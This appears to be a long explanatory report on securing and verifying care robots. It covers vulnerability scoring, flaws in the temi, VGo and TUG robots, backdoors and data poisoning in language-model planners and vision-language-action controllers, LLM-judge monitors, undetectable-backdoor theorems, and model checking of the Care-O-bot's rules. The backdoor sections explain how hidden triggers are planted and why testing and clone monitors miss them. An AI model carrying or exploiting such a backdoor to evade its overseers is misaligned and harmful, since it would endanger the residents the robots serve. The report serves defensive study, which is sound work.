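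Grey-box testers may start with a network diagram or some documentation. The McAfee researchers had no such material, but they reached a similar position by extracting the software. According to del Rio Manzanas, earlier testers of two other telepresence robots, Double and VGo, also began by extracting the software. Closed code made the programs on the robot and the phone laborious to analyse, because the researchers had to trace the calling function backwards through a very large program. They could not study the programs on the maker's servers this way, because owning a robot does not provide a copy of them.

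Even with the maker's full source code, a tester still has to deal with suppliers' closed firmware, any learned model, and more code than anyone can read carefully. Even so, a buyer who can get the maker to commission a white-box test from an outside firm should usually prefer it to a black-box test. A real attacker can buy a robot and take its software apart, as the researchers did, which weakens the usual argument that black-box testing imitates a real attack.

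### How the severity score works

The 9.4 for temi is a score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a non-profit organisation for security response teams. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a study of scoring systems, describes version 3 of CVSS as the most widely used, although version 4 is newer.

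ICS-CERT's *Vecna VGo Robot (Update A)* (2018), an American government advisory, lists five flaws in the VGo telepresence robot. One of them, with a severity score of 8.8, could let an attacker on a nearby network run commands on the robot.

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, set out the formula. One half measures how easy the attack is. It multiplies a constant by weights for the attacker's position (0.62 for a nearby network), the complexity of the attack (0.77 for low), the privileges the attacker needs (0.85 for none) and the help needed from a user (0.85 for none):

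Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The other half measures the damage to confidentiality (whether outsiders can read data), integrity (whether they can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working). A serious loss counts as 0.56, a limited one as 0.22 and none as 0. The VGo flaw involves a serious loss of all three:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87

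The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

None of these terms refers to a person's body. A flaw with the same ratings in a lifting robot would also score 8.8, although an intruder could use it to drop someone. A dangerous flaw can even score lower if it does little damage to data. Suppose that an attacker on a care home's network could change only a lifting robot's top speed, and could neither read any data nor shut the robot down. The flaw would score 4.3 if the assessor rated the loss of integrity as limited, or 6.5 if the assessor considered the altered setting serious. Both scores are medium, and ICS-CERT gave a 6.5 to a VGo flaw that let an attacker capture software updates.

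CVSS also gives a low weight, 0.2, to attacks that require touching the machine, on the assumption that computers are kept in restricted rooms. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues object that anyone can walk up to some robots. The VGo had such a flaw, which might have let a person standing beside it take full control of its software. The flaw scored 6.8, and the maker had not addressed it when the advisory came out.

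Other scoring methods have similar gaps. PatrIoT, the testing method that del Rio Manzanas followed, by default gives its lowest impact value to attacks that only stop a device from working. But stopping a robot that watches for falls may be the most dangerous attack on it.

### A score designed for robots

Mayoral Vilches and colleagues, who worked at the security firms Alias Robotics and IOActive, proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS). It keeps the structure of CVSS version 3 and adds a safety term to the impact score. The term is 0.15 if the flaw could harm the robot's surroundings and 0.35 if it could harm people, both multiplied by 1.2. RVSS raises the exploitability score of older flaws to penalise makers who leave them unfixed. It gives more weight to physical attacks on robots in public places, and it scores shared software components by their reasonable worst case,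 whereas CVSS would often score them 0.

The table compares the two systems. The first four rows come from the proposal. The last row applies the proposal's formula to the invented lifting robot, with the loss of integrity rated serious and the age of the flaw unknown.

| Flaw | CVSS v3 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Robotis toy and teaching robots: no check on who controls them | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| VGo: commands from a nearby network | 8.8 | 10.0 |
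| Universal Robots industrial arms: remote takeover | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Shared robot communication software: fails to quit | 0 | 5.9 |
| Lifting robot: altered top speed | 6.5 | 9.2 |

The lifting robot moves from medium to critical, which seems right. The toys move down, mainly because an attacker would normally have to be close to them. But although Mayoral Vilches and colleagues thought the VGo posed little danger to anyone, even the smaller of the two safety values raised its score to 10.0, the same as that of an industrial arm that could seriously injure someone. A hospital with both machines could not use the scores to decide which to repair first. The fourth row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they assumed, without demonstrating it, that the bug would let an attacker take control. The four examples illustrate the scoring system but don't validate it, because there are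 so few and Mayoral Vilches and colleagues chose them.

Version 4.0 of CVSS, released in 2023, moved in this direction by adding a safety value for cases in which a person "can be predictably injured", as CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* puts it. But *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026), a paper on security compliance in critical infrastructure, points out that the supplemental safety value does not directly change the base score, the number that advisories usually print. An analyst can include safety in a score adjusted to a particular site, but few care homes employ such an analyst.

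CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* scale instead describes harm in words, covering physical injury, environmental damage, financial loss and psychological harm. At one of its lower levels, however, psychological harm has to affect "multiple persons", and a companion robot often has only one user.

### The TUG hospital robots

Two years after the temi case, researchers at the security company Cynerio found similar flaws in TUG, a wheeled robot from Aethon that carries medicines and supplies around hospitals, while auditing a customer's hospital. According to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*, one of the researchers noticed odd network traffic that seemed to come from lift and door sensors. The traffic led to a web portal with maps of the hospital and pictures and video from the robots.

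CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, a US government advisory, lists five flaws, all in the server that controls the robots. The most severe scored 9.8 because it let an attacker with no account take control of the robots. The other four scored between 7.6 and 8.2, and two of them were missing checks on what a user may do. The Hacker News' *JekyllBot:5 Flaws Let Attackers Take Control of Aethon TUG Hospital Robots* adds that an attacker could have delayed medicine deliveries, which would have harmed patients even if no robot touched them.

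Precaution would have protected TUG robots better than it would have protected temi. A TUG system does not need to be on the open internet, but some hospitals had connected it, and a firewall would have kept most outsiders out. Aethon checked that every site had a firewall and also repaired the software. The attacks on temi used the same online services that the robot needed for its calls, so the separate network that McAfee recommends for such devices would not have stopped them.

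### What a clean retest covers

The flaws in the three robots (missing permission checks, shared secrets and unencrypted updates) also occur in websites and office software. None of them was in a learned model. A maker can find and repair such flaws with established methods even if the robot's planner remains opaque. This is encouraging for a care home, since an attacker will probably try the easiest way in first.

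The McAfee researchers concentrated on temi's calls because an attacker could do the most damage there. Flaws tend to turn up where people look for them, so their findings are not evidence that learned models are secure. Finding out whether someone could mislead a learned planner takes a different kind of test.

The retest of temi was narrower still. Before the repair, an attacker who knew the right phone number would very probably have succeeded, so a manager could conclude that an attempted attack had at least a one in ten chance of working. After the repair, those attacks failed, but nobody had measured the chance that some other attack would work. A failed test can be enough to show that the risk is above a limit like this, but a pass removes only some of the reasons for worry. Estimating how many flaws remain unfound takes repeated audits.

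A manager who receives a clean test report should therefore ask which version of the software the testers examined, how much of the code they could see and which parts were off limits.

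## Testing a learned controller against deliberate manipulation

McAfee's researchers attacked temi through software that an engineer could read, repair and test again. A learned controller is harder to secure because an attacker may be able to make it misbehave without breaking into the robot, and the maker may find nothing in the code to repair.

### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model replaces the planner and much of the control software. *TrapVLA* (2026), a study of attacks on such models, uses a typical robot, which has a six-jointed arm, a camera overlooking the table and another on the wrist. Several times a second, software converts the latest images and the instruction into long lists of numbers. The model combines these with its weights, the numbers set during training, and produces a short list of numbers that specifies how far the hand should move in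 each direction, how it should turn, and whether the gripper should open or close. The arm makes that small movement, and the cycle repeats with new images.

The controller learns its weights from demonstrations, in which a person typically steers the arm through a task while a computer records the images and movements. The robot in *TrapVLA* learned each of its two tasks from 50 demonstrations.

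The code that runs the model is generic, mostly multiplication and addition. The same code can make the robot hand a resident a cup or drop it, depending on the weights. An auditor therefore can't tell which the robot will do by reading the code, and an attacker can change its behaviour by altering only the weights.

An attacker can manipulate a learned controller while the robot is in use by showing it an altered input. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), describe a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle, although nobody had tampered with the classifier. An attacker can also act earlier, by poisoning the training data. In their example, 8% false data in a drug-dosing system changed the doses of half the patients by about 75%. Poisoned data can also leave a backdoor with a secret trigger.

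### The mock hand at IROS 2026

At the IROS 2026 robotics conference, a team from Binghamton University presented a robot that started to serve an apple and then brought a toy knife down on a toy hand. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack. It targeted a language model that writes a plan in words, which other software then turns into movements, so the experiment is not direct evidence about vision-language-action models.

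Robot companies often use a large language model on a central server and adapt it to their own tasks with a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers sent with every request. Researchers planted a backdoor in the soft prompt by poisoning its training data, without changing the large model. A nonsense word in the request then caused the model to produce a harmful plan.

Researchers attacked seven openly available language models and tested them on household tasks from a public collection. When a trigger word was present, the attacks succeeded between 97.3% and 100% of the time. Without one, at least 99.4% of the plans contained no harmful step.

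The success rate slightly overstates how often the planner produced the full harmful plan, because it gives partial credit. A plan with only the first two of the three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut the hand) would score two thirds. If every shortfall in the 97.3% result came from a missing last step, about 8% of the plans would have omitted the cut. The manipulation would still have succeeded 92% of the time, so the planner would still be highly vulnerable.

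More importantly, these percentages describe written plans. For the physical robot, an arm on a wheeled Segway base, Al Nahian and colleagues report neither a number of runs nor a success rate. They present it as a demonstration that a robot can execute such a plan, and it is good evidence only of that. Some press coverage obscured this distinction. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, wrote of near-100% success "across various robot models", but the study tested various language models and only one robot, which was not a humanoid.

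The team also didn't test proprietary models or healthcare tasks, and it found no public planning data for the latter. The attacker also has to supply the training data or do the tuning, and later get the trigger word into an instruction. The first step is plausible. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, points out in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party. The second step could be easy in a care home if the robot takes spoken orders from anyone in the room.

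Ordinary testing might not have alerted a buyer to the attack. Al Nahian and colleagues tested five of the models before and after the attack by running ordinary requests for six tasks through a household simulator. Average success rose slightly in all five, for example from 49.9% to 52.2%. Success at single tasks changed much more. One model's success at petting a cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%, and another's at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Somebody with a clean copy of the model might have wondered about those changes, but a buyer normally has none, and the changes could also come from ordinary variation in training.

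#### A second model as judge

The same laboratory tested a defence in which another language model examines the robot's plan and stops the robot if a step looks harmful. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) inserted harmful behaviours into 750 harmless household plans. They tested six models as the judge. When the models read a whole plan at once, the best caught 95.5% of the harmful plans and the worst caught 50.7%.

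The models then examined one step at a time, with a running record of the room. This helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones raise more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92.9% to 68.9%, partly because it flagged harmless steps such as walking towards a bin. In a care home, where attacks would be much rarer than in the test collection, the share of correct alarms would be lower still. Staff who have to restart the robot after every false alarm may well switch the judge off.

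Shiqi Zhang, who worked on both papers, calls the defence "reasonably accurate" in Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. That seems fair for accidents and clumsy attacks. But the 95.5% figure is an average over plans that the researchers chose, and an attacker who can test plans against a copy of the judge will pick one it misses. The defence also depends on the judge being trustworthy, and the judge is a second opaque component.

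### Poisoned vision-language-action models

Attacks on vision-language-action models have produced similar results, and these tests more often involve real robot arms. *State Backdoor* (2026) reports success in more than 90% of attempts across five models and five real-world tasks, with normal performance unaffected. The trigger was the arm's starting position, so a bystander would not have seen a strange object or heard a strange word.

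Poisoning a small part of the training data can be enough. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports an attack on a related kind of learned controller in which five altered demonstrations were enough. The arm dropped what it was lifting when a common workplace object was in view, yet it completed as many as ten out of ten normal runs. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) poisoned a few samples and then disabled a real robot with a trigger word. They warn that open-source robotics largely trusts contributions from its community. A small maker of care robots that downloads free demonstrations would be exposed to such an attack.

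Some backdoor attacks are easier to notice than others. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while the robot runs, illustrates three known attacks on a simulated arm whose task is to put groceries in a basket. In the first, the arm wanders away from the table. In the second, developed in *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the gripper opens at the wrong moment, which could scald somebody if it were holding a hot drink over their lap. In the third, the arm smoothly picks up and delivers the wrong object. A carer would notice the first two but might easily mistake the third for normal operation.

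Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, also apply their defence while the model is in use, arguing that end users cannot audit how others built it. This is a sensible time to apply a defence, but the choice implies that examining the model before sale may not be enough.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

A maker might hope to settle the matter with a large number of ordinary trials. Suppose a robot hands over a cup 3,000 times, in situations drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run of *n* trials is

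(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If a robot fails each trial independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing all *n* trials is about e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1%. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

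A robot that makes 40 handovers a day makes 14,600 a year, so a 0.1% failure rate would mean about 15 failures a year. The table applies the same rule to other numbers of trials.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a year still possible at 40 handovers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,460 |
| 300 | 1% | 146 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 |
| 43,800 | 0.007% | 1 |

One robot working at its normal pace would take three years to complete the trials in the last row. If an update changed the weights during that time, the count would have to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different controller. The laboratory result of ten normal runs out of ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, calculated exactly because the approximation is too rough for so few runs.

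The bound is nevertheless real knowledge about accidents. It lapses under attack because it limits an average. Let D(*x*) be the probability of meeting situation *x* in ordinary use, and let f(*x*) be 1 if the robot fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. Random trials estimate

failure rate in ordinary use = Σ D(*x*) f(*x*)

An attacker doesn't draw situations from D. The failure rate that matters against an attacker is

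failure rate under attack = max f(*x*), over every *x* the attacker can bring about

and this equals 1 as soon as one such situation exists. Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one request in a billion. Then 3,000 random trials have about three chances in a million of including it. The robot passes, the bound of 0.1% is correct, and the attack works every time. More trials would not help much. Even a million would miss the trigger 99.9% of the time.

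Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if they try likely kinds of trigger than if they test at random. When the Binghamton team planted ten triggers in one model, other words set off the harmful plan in up to 2.5% of cases. If that rate held for odd words in general, a tester who added 100 of them to ordinary requests would have about a 92% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once, whereas 3,000 sensible requests might reveal nothing. The tester has to guess what kind of trigger to look for, though, and testing odd words would miss a trigger such as the arm's starting position. A mathematical proof would remove the guesswork by covering every input, but proofs about neural networks are still far from covering a whole model of this size.

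### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The Binghamton backdoor leaked because its makers had not perfectly separated the triggers from other words. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a more capable attacker can sometimes avoid leaks altogether.

In their setting, a client pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. With two classes, written +1 and −1, an honest company returns a classifier *h*. A dishonest one returns *h̃* together with a secret key that it keeps for itself. With the key, it can take any input *x* and make a slightly altered input *x′* for which

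*h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier. As is usual in cryptography, a procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

Their result for testers who can only query the model covers any classifier. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. Roughly, the backdoored model checks whether an input carries a valid signature in its fine details, and changes its answer if so. Without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, which is not feasible. Even someone who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot make a new one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*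 (2026) describes the assumption needed for undetectability here, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as minimal by the standards of cryptography.

The other result holds even when the tester can see everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers that training started from. It applies only to particular training methods, namely random Fourier features and a method for simple networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest company follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

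The first result is more disturbing for a care home, because the home or its testing firm will usually be able only to query the robot. Neither 3,000 random trials nor a clever search would reveal such a backdoor.

#### Limits of the theorem

The theorem shows that a dishonest trainer could plant such a backdoor, but it isn't evidence that anyone has. It also relies on assumptions that almost all cryptographers accept but nobody has proved. The result about query access doesn't rule out detection by an inspector who examines the model's internals, where the signature checker could be found. The result that does cover such inspectors applies to much simpler models than those that drive robots. The theorem is also about classifiers, not controllers that move a robot's arms. In practice, the backdoor would work only if every digit of the signature arrived intact. Camera noise would probably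 corrupt a signature hidden in the faint details of a picture, although a typed command could carry one unchanged.

Some of these limits are shrinking. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to extend the guarantee to modern image classifiers. In tests on blood-cell images, the trigger made one backdoored network mistake one cell type for another 96% of the time, compared with 19% for a clean network. The backdoored network's accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98%. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* strengthens the guarantee, presenting backdoored models that no algorithm can distinguish from clean ones, however much computing power it has.

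The theorem also doesn't make every backdoor undetectable, and the kind a small criminal group could plant is probably easier to detect. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. It argues that if training on labelled examples can teach a model the rule for what counts as a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

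However, the defender needs the model's weights and examples that include the trigger. A maker investigating an attack might have both, but a care home that has never been attacked has no triggered examples and usually no weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot find a backdoor can still try to remove or disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered several ways. The client could train the model a little further, but the researchers show that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to every input works only if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. The client could also supply the random numbers and require the company to prove that it trained the model correctly. That would prevent the tampering with random numbers, but it suits a client who only rents computing power better than one who also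 relies on the company's expertise, as most makers of care robots would.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a cleverer method and compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo *n*, where the count returns to zero on reaching *n*, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program for three easier-to-trust sums:

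*x* + *y* = (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

With *n* = 100, *x* = 40, *y* = 25 and *u* = 71, the program works out 40 + 71 = 11 and 25 − 71 = 54, and then 11 + 54 = 65. An attacker who knows that the program fails on 40 + 25 gains nothing, because the user never asks the program for that sum. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the whole calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. The user repeats it with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right.

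Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of this method work for learned models, without looking inside them, if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, such as a linear relationship, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. This condition depends on the task, so a dishonest trainer cannot change whether it holds.

A care robot's task seems unlikely to meet this condition. The method needs a way to reconstruct the right answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions. Nobody knows how to work out the right way to hand a cup to one resident from the right movements in a random set of other rooms. The result is encouraging in principle and could perhaps already help with a simple component, such as a model that predicts battery life, but it doesn't clean a vision-language-action model.

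### Control instead of trust

Three years before the theorem, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi had argued that learned systems used for cybersecurity do not deserve trust. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as delegating it while keeping some control, including the power to stop it. Trust is justified only if one can estimate how likely the system is to behave as expected, usually from its past behaviour. But an attacked system may behave as expected until the trigger appears, so a good record doesn't rule out a dormant attack. They conclude that people may delegate cybersecurity tasks to learned systems but should keep controlling them.

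The practical claim concerns what evidence would justify leaving the checks out, so it holds even if one objects that the argument relies heavily on its definition of trust. In ordinary speech, a nurse can trust an infusion pump and still check its display. Taddeo and colleagues thought that past behaviour was weak evidence of security. Later results strengthen their case, since the theorem shows that in some cases a deliberate search is weak evidence too.

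Their three requirements for keeping control work less well, partly because of cost. They were thinking of national infrastructure and admit that ordinary companies may find the full set too expensive.

They want suppliers to develop models in house, using data the suppliers have collected and checked themselves. This would have stopped the Binghamton attack, which depended on an outsider's data or tuning. It is the most useful of the three measures where a company can do it, but a maker that starts from somebody else's large model has not developed its model in house, even if it carefully gathers its own demonstrations.

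They also want adversarial training, in which developers attack the model and train it on the results. This could well make a robot harder to fool with manipulated images. But it does not protect a buyer from a dishonest trainer, because the theorem implies that a classifier with a hidden weakness at every input can be indistinguishable from one made robust by adversarial training.

The final proposal is to constantly compare the robot with a clone, a copy of the same system running in controlled conditions, and sound an alarm if their behavior diverges. This should catch an intruder who alters the robot after delivery. It would miss a backdoor planted during training, because the clone would have the same backdoor. Given the same trigger, both would open the gripper at the same moment, and the monitor would detect no difference. A second model trained by another company on other data would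 be a better comparison. However, the two models would often lift a cup in different but equally harmless ways, and a threshold loose enough to allow for this might also let an attack through.

The case for control is much stronger if control means limiting what the robot can do, regardless of its model's output. In the Binghamton demonstration, the planner output "cut" and "hand", and the software below it carried out the command. A fixed rule that allowed cutting only on a list of foods would have rejected that step, whether the cause was a backdoor, a manipulated input or an ordinary error. A runtime monitor can enforce such rules without identifying the attack, so a correct monitor would block forbidden commands even if they came from an undetectable backdoor in the model.

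Such limits work for harms that people can define in advance and the monitor can measure, such as excessive speed or force, entering a forbidden room or opening the gripper in mid-air. They do little against a robot that moves gently and stays where it should but delivers the wrong object, such as somebody else's tablets. A home that uses a robot to deliver medication would still need a person to check the name on the box.

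## Proving what a care robot will do: Care-O-bot

A proof can cover situations that no tester would think to try, but only if someone can write down a model of the robot. Researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Hertfordshire tried to prove how the Care-O-bot would behave, a home assistant whose decisions follow readable rules. Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, designed it as a kind of butler, with an arm, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice. It worked in Hertfordshire's Robot House, a three-bedroom suburban house with more than 50 sensors, which detect things like whether someone is sitting on the sofa or has left the fridge open.

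### Thirty-one readable rules

The robot chooses its next task from a database of 31 rules, each with a condition and a list of actions. One rule applies when the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet alerted anyone. The robot then turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white and says "The fridge door is open!" Finally, it offers choices on its screen and records that it has given the alert.

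Several conditions can hold at once, so every rule has a priority between 0 and 90. The fridge alert has priority 60, answering the doorbell 70 and the five o'clock medicine reminder 50. Some rules, including the fridge alert, always finish once they start. A higher-priority rule can interrupt the rest, including the medicine reminder.

An engineer could read and understand all 31 rules in one sitting, but would struggle to foresee every order in which they might pre-empt or interrupt one another.

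### Checking every run of the model

Model checking is a kind of formal verification in which a computer examines every possible run of a model. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues applied it to the Care-O-bot's rules with an open-source program called NuSMV.

They first decided what a snapshot of the house, or *state*, should contain. Each state includes, among other things, whether the fridge is open, where the robot is, what it is saying, which rule it is following and which step it has reached.

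They then specified which states can follow which. The rules determine what the robot does, but the sensor readings can change at any moment, for example when the doorbell rings or the television is turned off. The model can reach 130,593 states from its starting point.

The property to check also has to be exact. "Whenever the fridge door is left open, the resident is eventually told" becomes the following formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

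□((open ∧ ¬alerted) ⇒ ◇(in living room ∧ ◇ says "fridge door open"))

The square means "always" and the diamond "at some time in the future". The other symbols mean "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "implies" (⇒). The formula means that whenever the fridge is open and the robot has not alerted anyone, the robot will at some time be in the living room and will later say that the fridge door is open.

Finally, the program searches for a run that breaks the property. A run can go on forever, but the model has a finite number of states, so an endless run must eventually repeat one. The program therefore only has to look for a loop in which the alert never comes. If it finds one, it can print the run as a counterexample. If no such run exists, the property is true of the model.

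The fridge property was false, as Dixon and colleagues had expected, because the doorbell has a higher priority. If the bell rings just as the robot is about to choose the fridge rule, the robot answers the door instead. Somebody might close the fridge in the meantime, in which case the missing alert is harmless. But the bell could also ring every time the robot is about to choose the fridge rule, so that the fridge stays open and nobody is alerted. Both runs violate the formula, and a person has to judge which of them matters.

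The property becomes true if it applies only after the robot has selected the fridge rule, because nothing can interrupt that rule. Three of the seven properties were true and four were false. Another true property was that the robot always finishes raising its tray and then records that the tray is up. Two of the false properties concerned a resident who uses the screen to send the robot to the kitchen. The robot may never get there, even if it sets off. Each check took 6.4 to 12.3 seconds on a desktop computer.

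The researchers correctly predicted all seven results, so the exercise revealed no unexpected fault. It still established something ordinary testing could easily miss, because a tester who sent the robot to the kitchen on a quiet afternoon would probably see it arrive every time.

### The same robot in different houses

The kitchen property had held in an earlier model. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) used another program, Spin, to check four properties of the same 31 rules, and all four held. In that model, the resident could do only one of five things at a time, or nothing, and the doorbell never rang. The model also left out the robot's priorities and interruptions. When Dixon and colleagues added those and let the sensors change freely, they could not prove any of the earlier properties.

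The team also tried to make the simulated resident more realistic. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2015) used a sensor log of a person living in the Robot House for about four and a half days. The log had 569 entries, such as getting into bed or preparing a hot drink. The researchers first replayed it exactly, although Spin could handle only the first 21 hours. They then let the simulated resident choose freely among 26 activities. Finally, they allowed activities to overlap, such as eating a meal while taking medicine, which gave 133 combinations.

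| Model of the house | States | Seconds per property | Properties that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: five actions, no doorbell | 652,573–746,497 | 20–31 | 4 of 4 |
| Fridge-door model: sensors change freely | 130,593 | 6–12 | 3 of 7 |
| 2015: six options an hour | 302,160–576,317 | 10–18 | 4 of 4 |
| 2015: 21 recorded hours | 45,272–114,501 | 3–8 | 4 of 4 |
| 2015: 26 activities | 1.1–1.3 million | 104–111 | 4 of 4 |
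| 2015: 133 combinations | 4.2–4.6 million | 848–872 | 4 of 4 |

A larger model is not necessarily a stricter test of the robot. The fridge-door model has far fewer states than the last model in the table, yet it violated properties similar to ones the larger model satisfied. The number of states mostly reflects how much computation the check needed. For assurance, it matters more whether the model includes the events that could make the robot fail.

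Repeating the checks after an update is also much quicker than repeating thousands of physical trials. If somebody adds a rule to the Care-O-bot's database, an engineer can add it to the model and rerun the checks in minutes. But the added rule makes the model larger, and Webster and colleagues warned in 2014 that more rules could exhaust the computer's memory.

### Adding an attacker

None of these models includes an attacker. Eklund, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, says an attacker might feed a connected robot false sensor data or take control of it remotely.

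The fridge-door model already covers much of the first threat, perhaps by accident. Its sensors may take any value at any moment, so its runs include those an attacker could cause by forging readings. The three true properties would still hold under such an attack, and the false ones suggest what the attacker could achieve. For example, a false doorbell signal, repeated at the right moments, could stop the robot from ever mentioning the fridge. It could probably suppress the medicine reminder too, since that has a lower priority than the fridge alert and can be interrupted. The 2014 and 2015 proofs do not cover this attack, because Webster and colleagues assumed that every sensor was accurate.

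The model needs a further change to cover forged commands. The Care-O-bot's database stores sensor readings alongside values the robot sets itself, such as whether its tray is up. An intruder who could write to the database might mark the fridge alert as already given, and the rule that gives it would never start. In the model, only the robot's rules can change that value, so none of the model's runs include this intrusion.

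To cover attacks, the modeller adds the attacker as another participant. At every step, the attacker may change any reading, insert any command or delete any message that the threat model allows. The program checks the property against every possible sequence of attacks. Adding the attacker multiplies the number of states, so the modeller has to choose the attacker's powers carefully.

Properties that promise a good event are especially vulnerable to this change. An engineer can often rescue such a promise with a *fairness assumption*, for example that the doorbell will sooner or later stay quiet long enough for the robot to do something else. This is reasonable for visitors, but an attacker has no reason to stop. Properties that forbid a bad event tend to hold up better, such as:

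□¬(arm moving ∧ person within reach ∧ ¬carer has approved)

If the arm stays still without an approval, an attacker cannot break this rule just by blocking messages. The proof also depends on how the robot checks who sent a message, because an attacker who forged an approval could break the rule.

An attack on a robot that watches for falls may consist only of blocking an alert, which a ban on bad movements would not prevent. The designer could instead require the nurses' station to sound an alarm if it receives no valid signal from the robot for a minute. An attacker could still silence the robot, but this would alert the nurses, provided that the attacker cannot tamper with the station and the station can distinguish a new signal from a recording.

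### A small network, checked by hand

All these proofs concern the robot's high-level decisions, not how it steers around furniture or moves its arm. Dixon and colleagues recommend aiming this kind of proof at decision-making. *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, a later talk by Dixon (2020), includes a slide by her colleague Michael Fisher, who argued that designers should keep a robot's parts separate and open to inspection, and that different parts may need different kinds of verification. A learned controller is not open to inspection in this way because it has no rules to translate, but it does perform a fixed calculation, and mathematicians can prove things about calculations.

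Suppose that a robot measures its distance *d* from a resident in metres, and a very small neural network sets its speed in metres per second. The network has two internal units, *h*₁ and *h*₂:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*d* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *d* − 0.5)

speed = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The resident is about a metre away, so *d* lies between 0.9 and 1.1. An engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.7.

The simplest method is to bound each part separately. Over this range, *h*₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and *h*₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the speed must be between 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit. The upper bound combines the largest *h*₁, which requires *d* = 1.1, with the smallest *h*₂, which requires *d* = 0.9, and the robot can't be at both distances at once.

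A tighter method keeps track of how both units depend on *d*. Both are positive throughout this range, so

speed = (2*d* − 1) − (*d* − 0.5) = *d* − 0.5

The true range of speeds is therefore 0.4 to 0.6, which is within the limit of 0.7. The engineer could also have proved that the limit holds by keeping the rough method and splitting the range of distances in two. Distances from 0.9 to 1.0 give speeds between 0.3 and 0.6, and distances from 1.0 to 1.1 give speeds between 0.4 and 0.7, so neither half exceeds the limit.

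Real tools use both ideas. They carry simple formulas for the bounds from layer to layer (*bound propagation*) and divide the problem where the bounds are too loose (*branch and bound*). When a unit might be either zero or positive, the tool may have to consider both cases, so 30 such units could produce more than a billion combinations.

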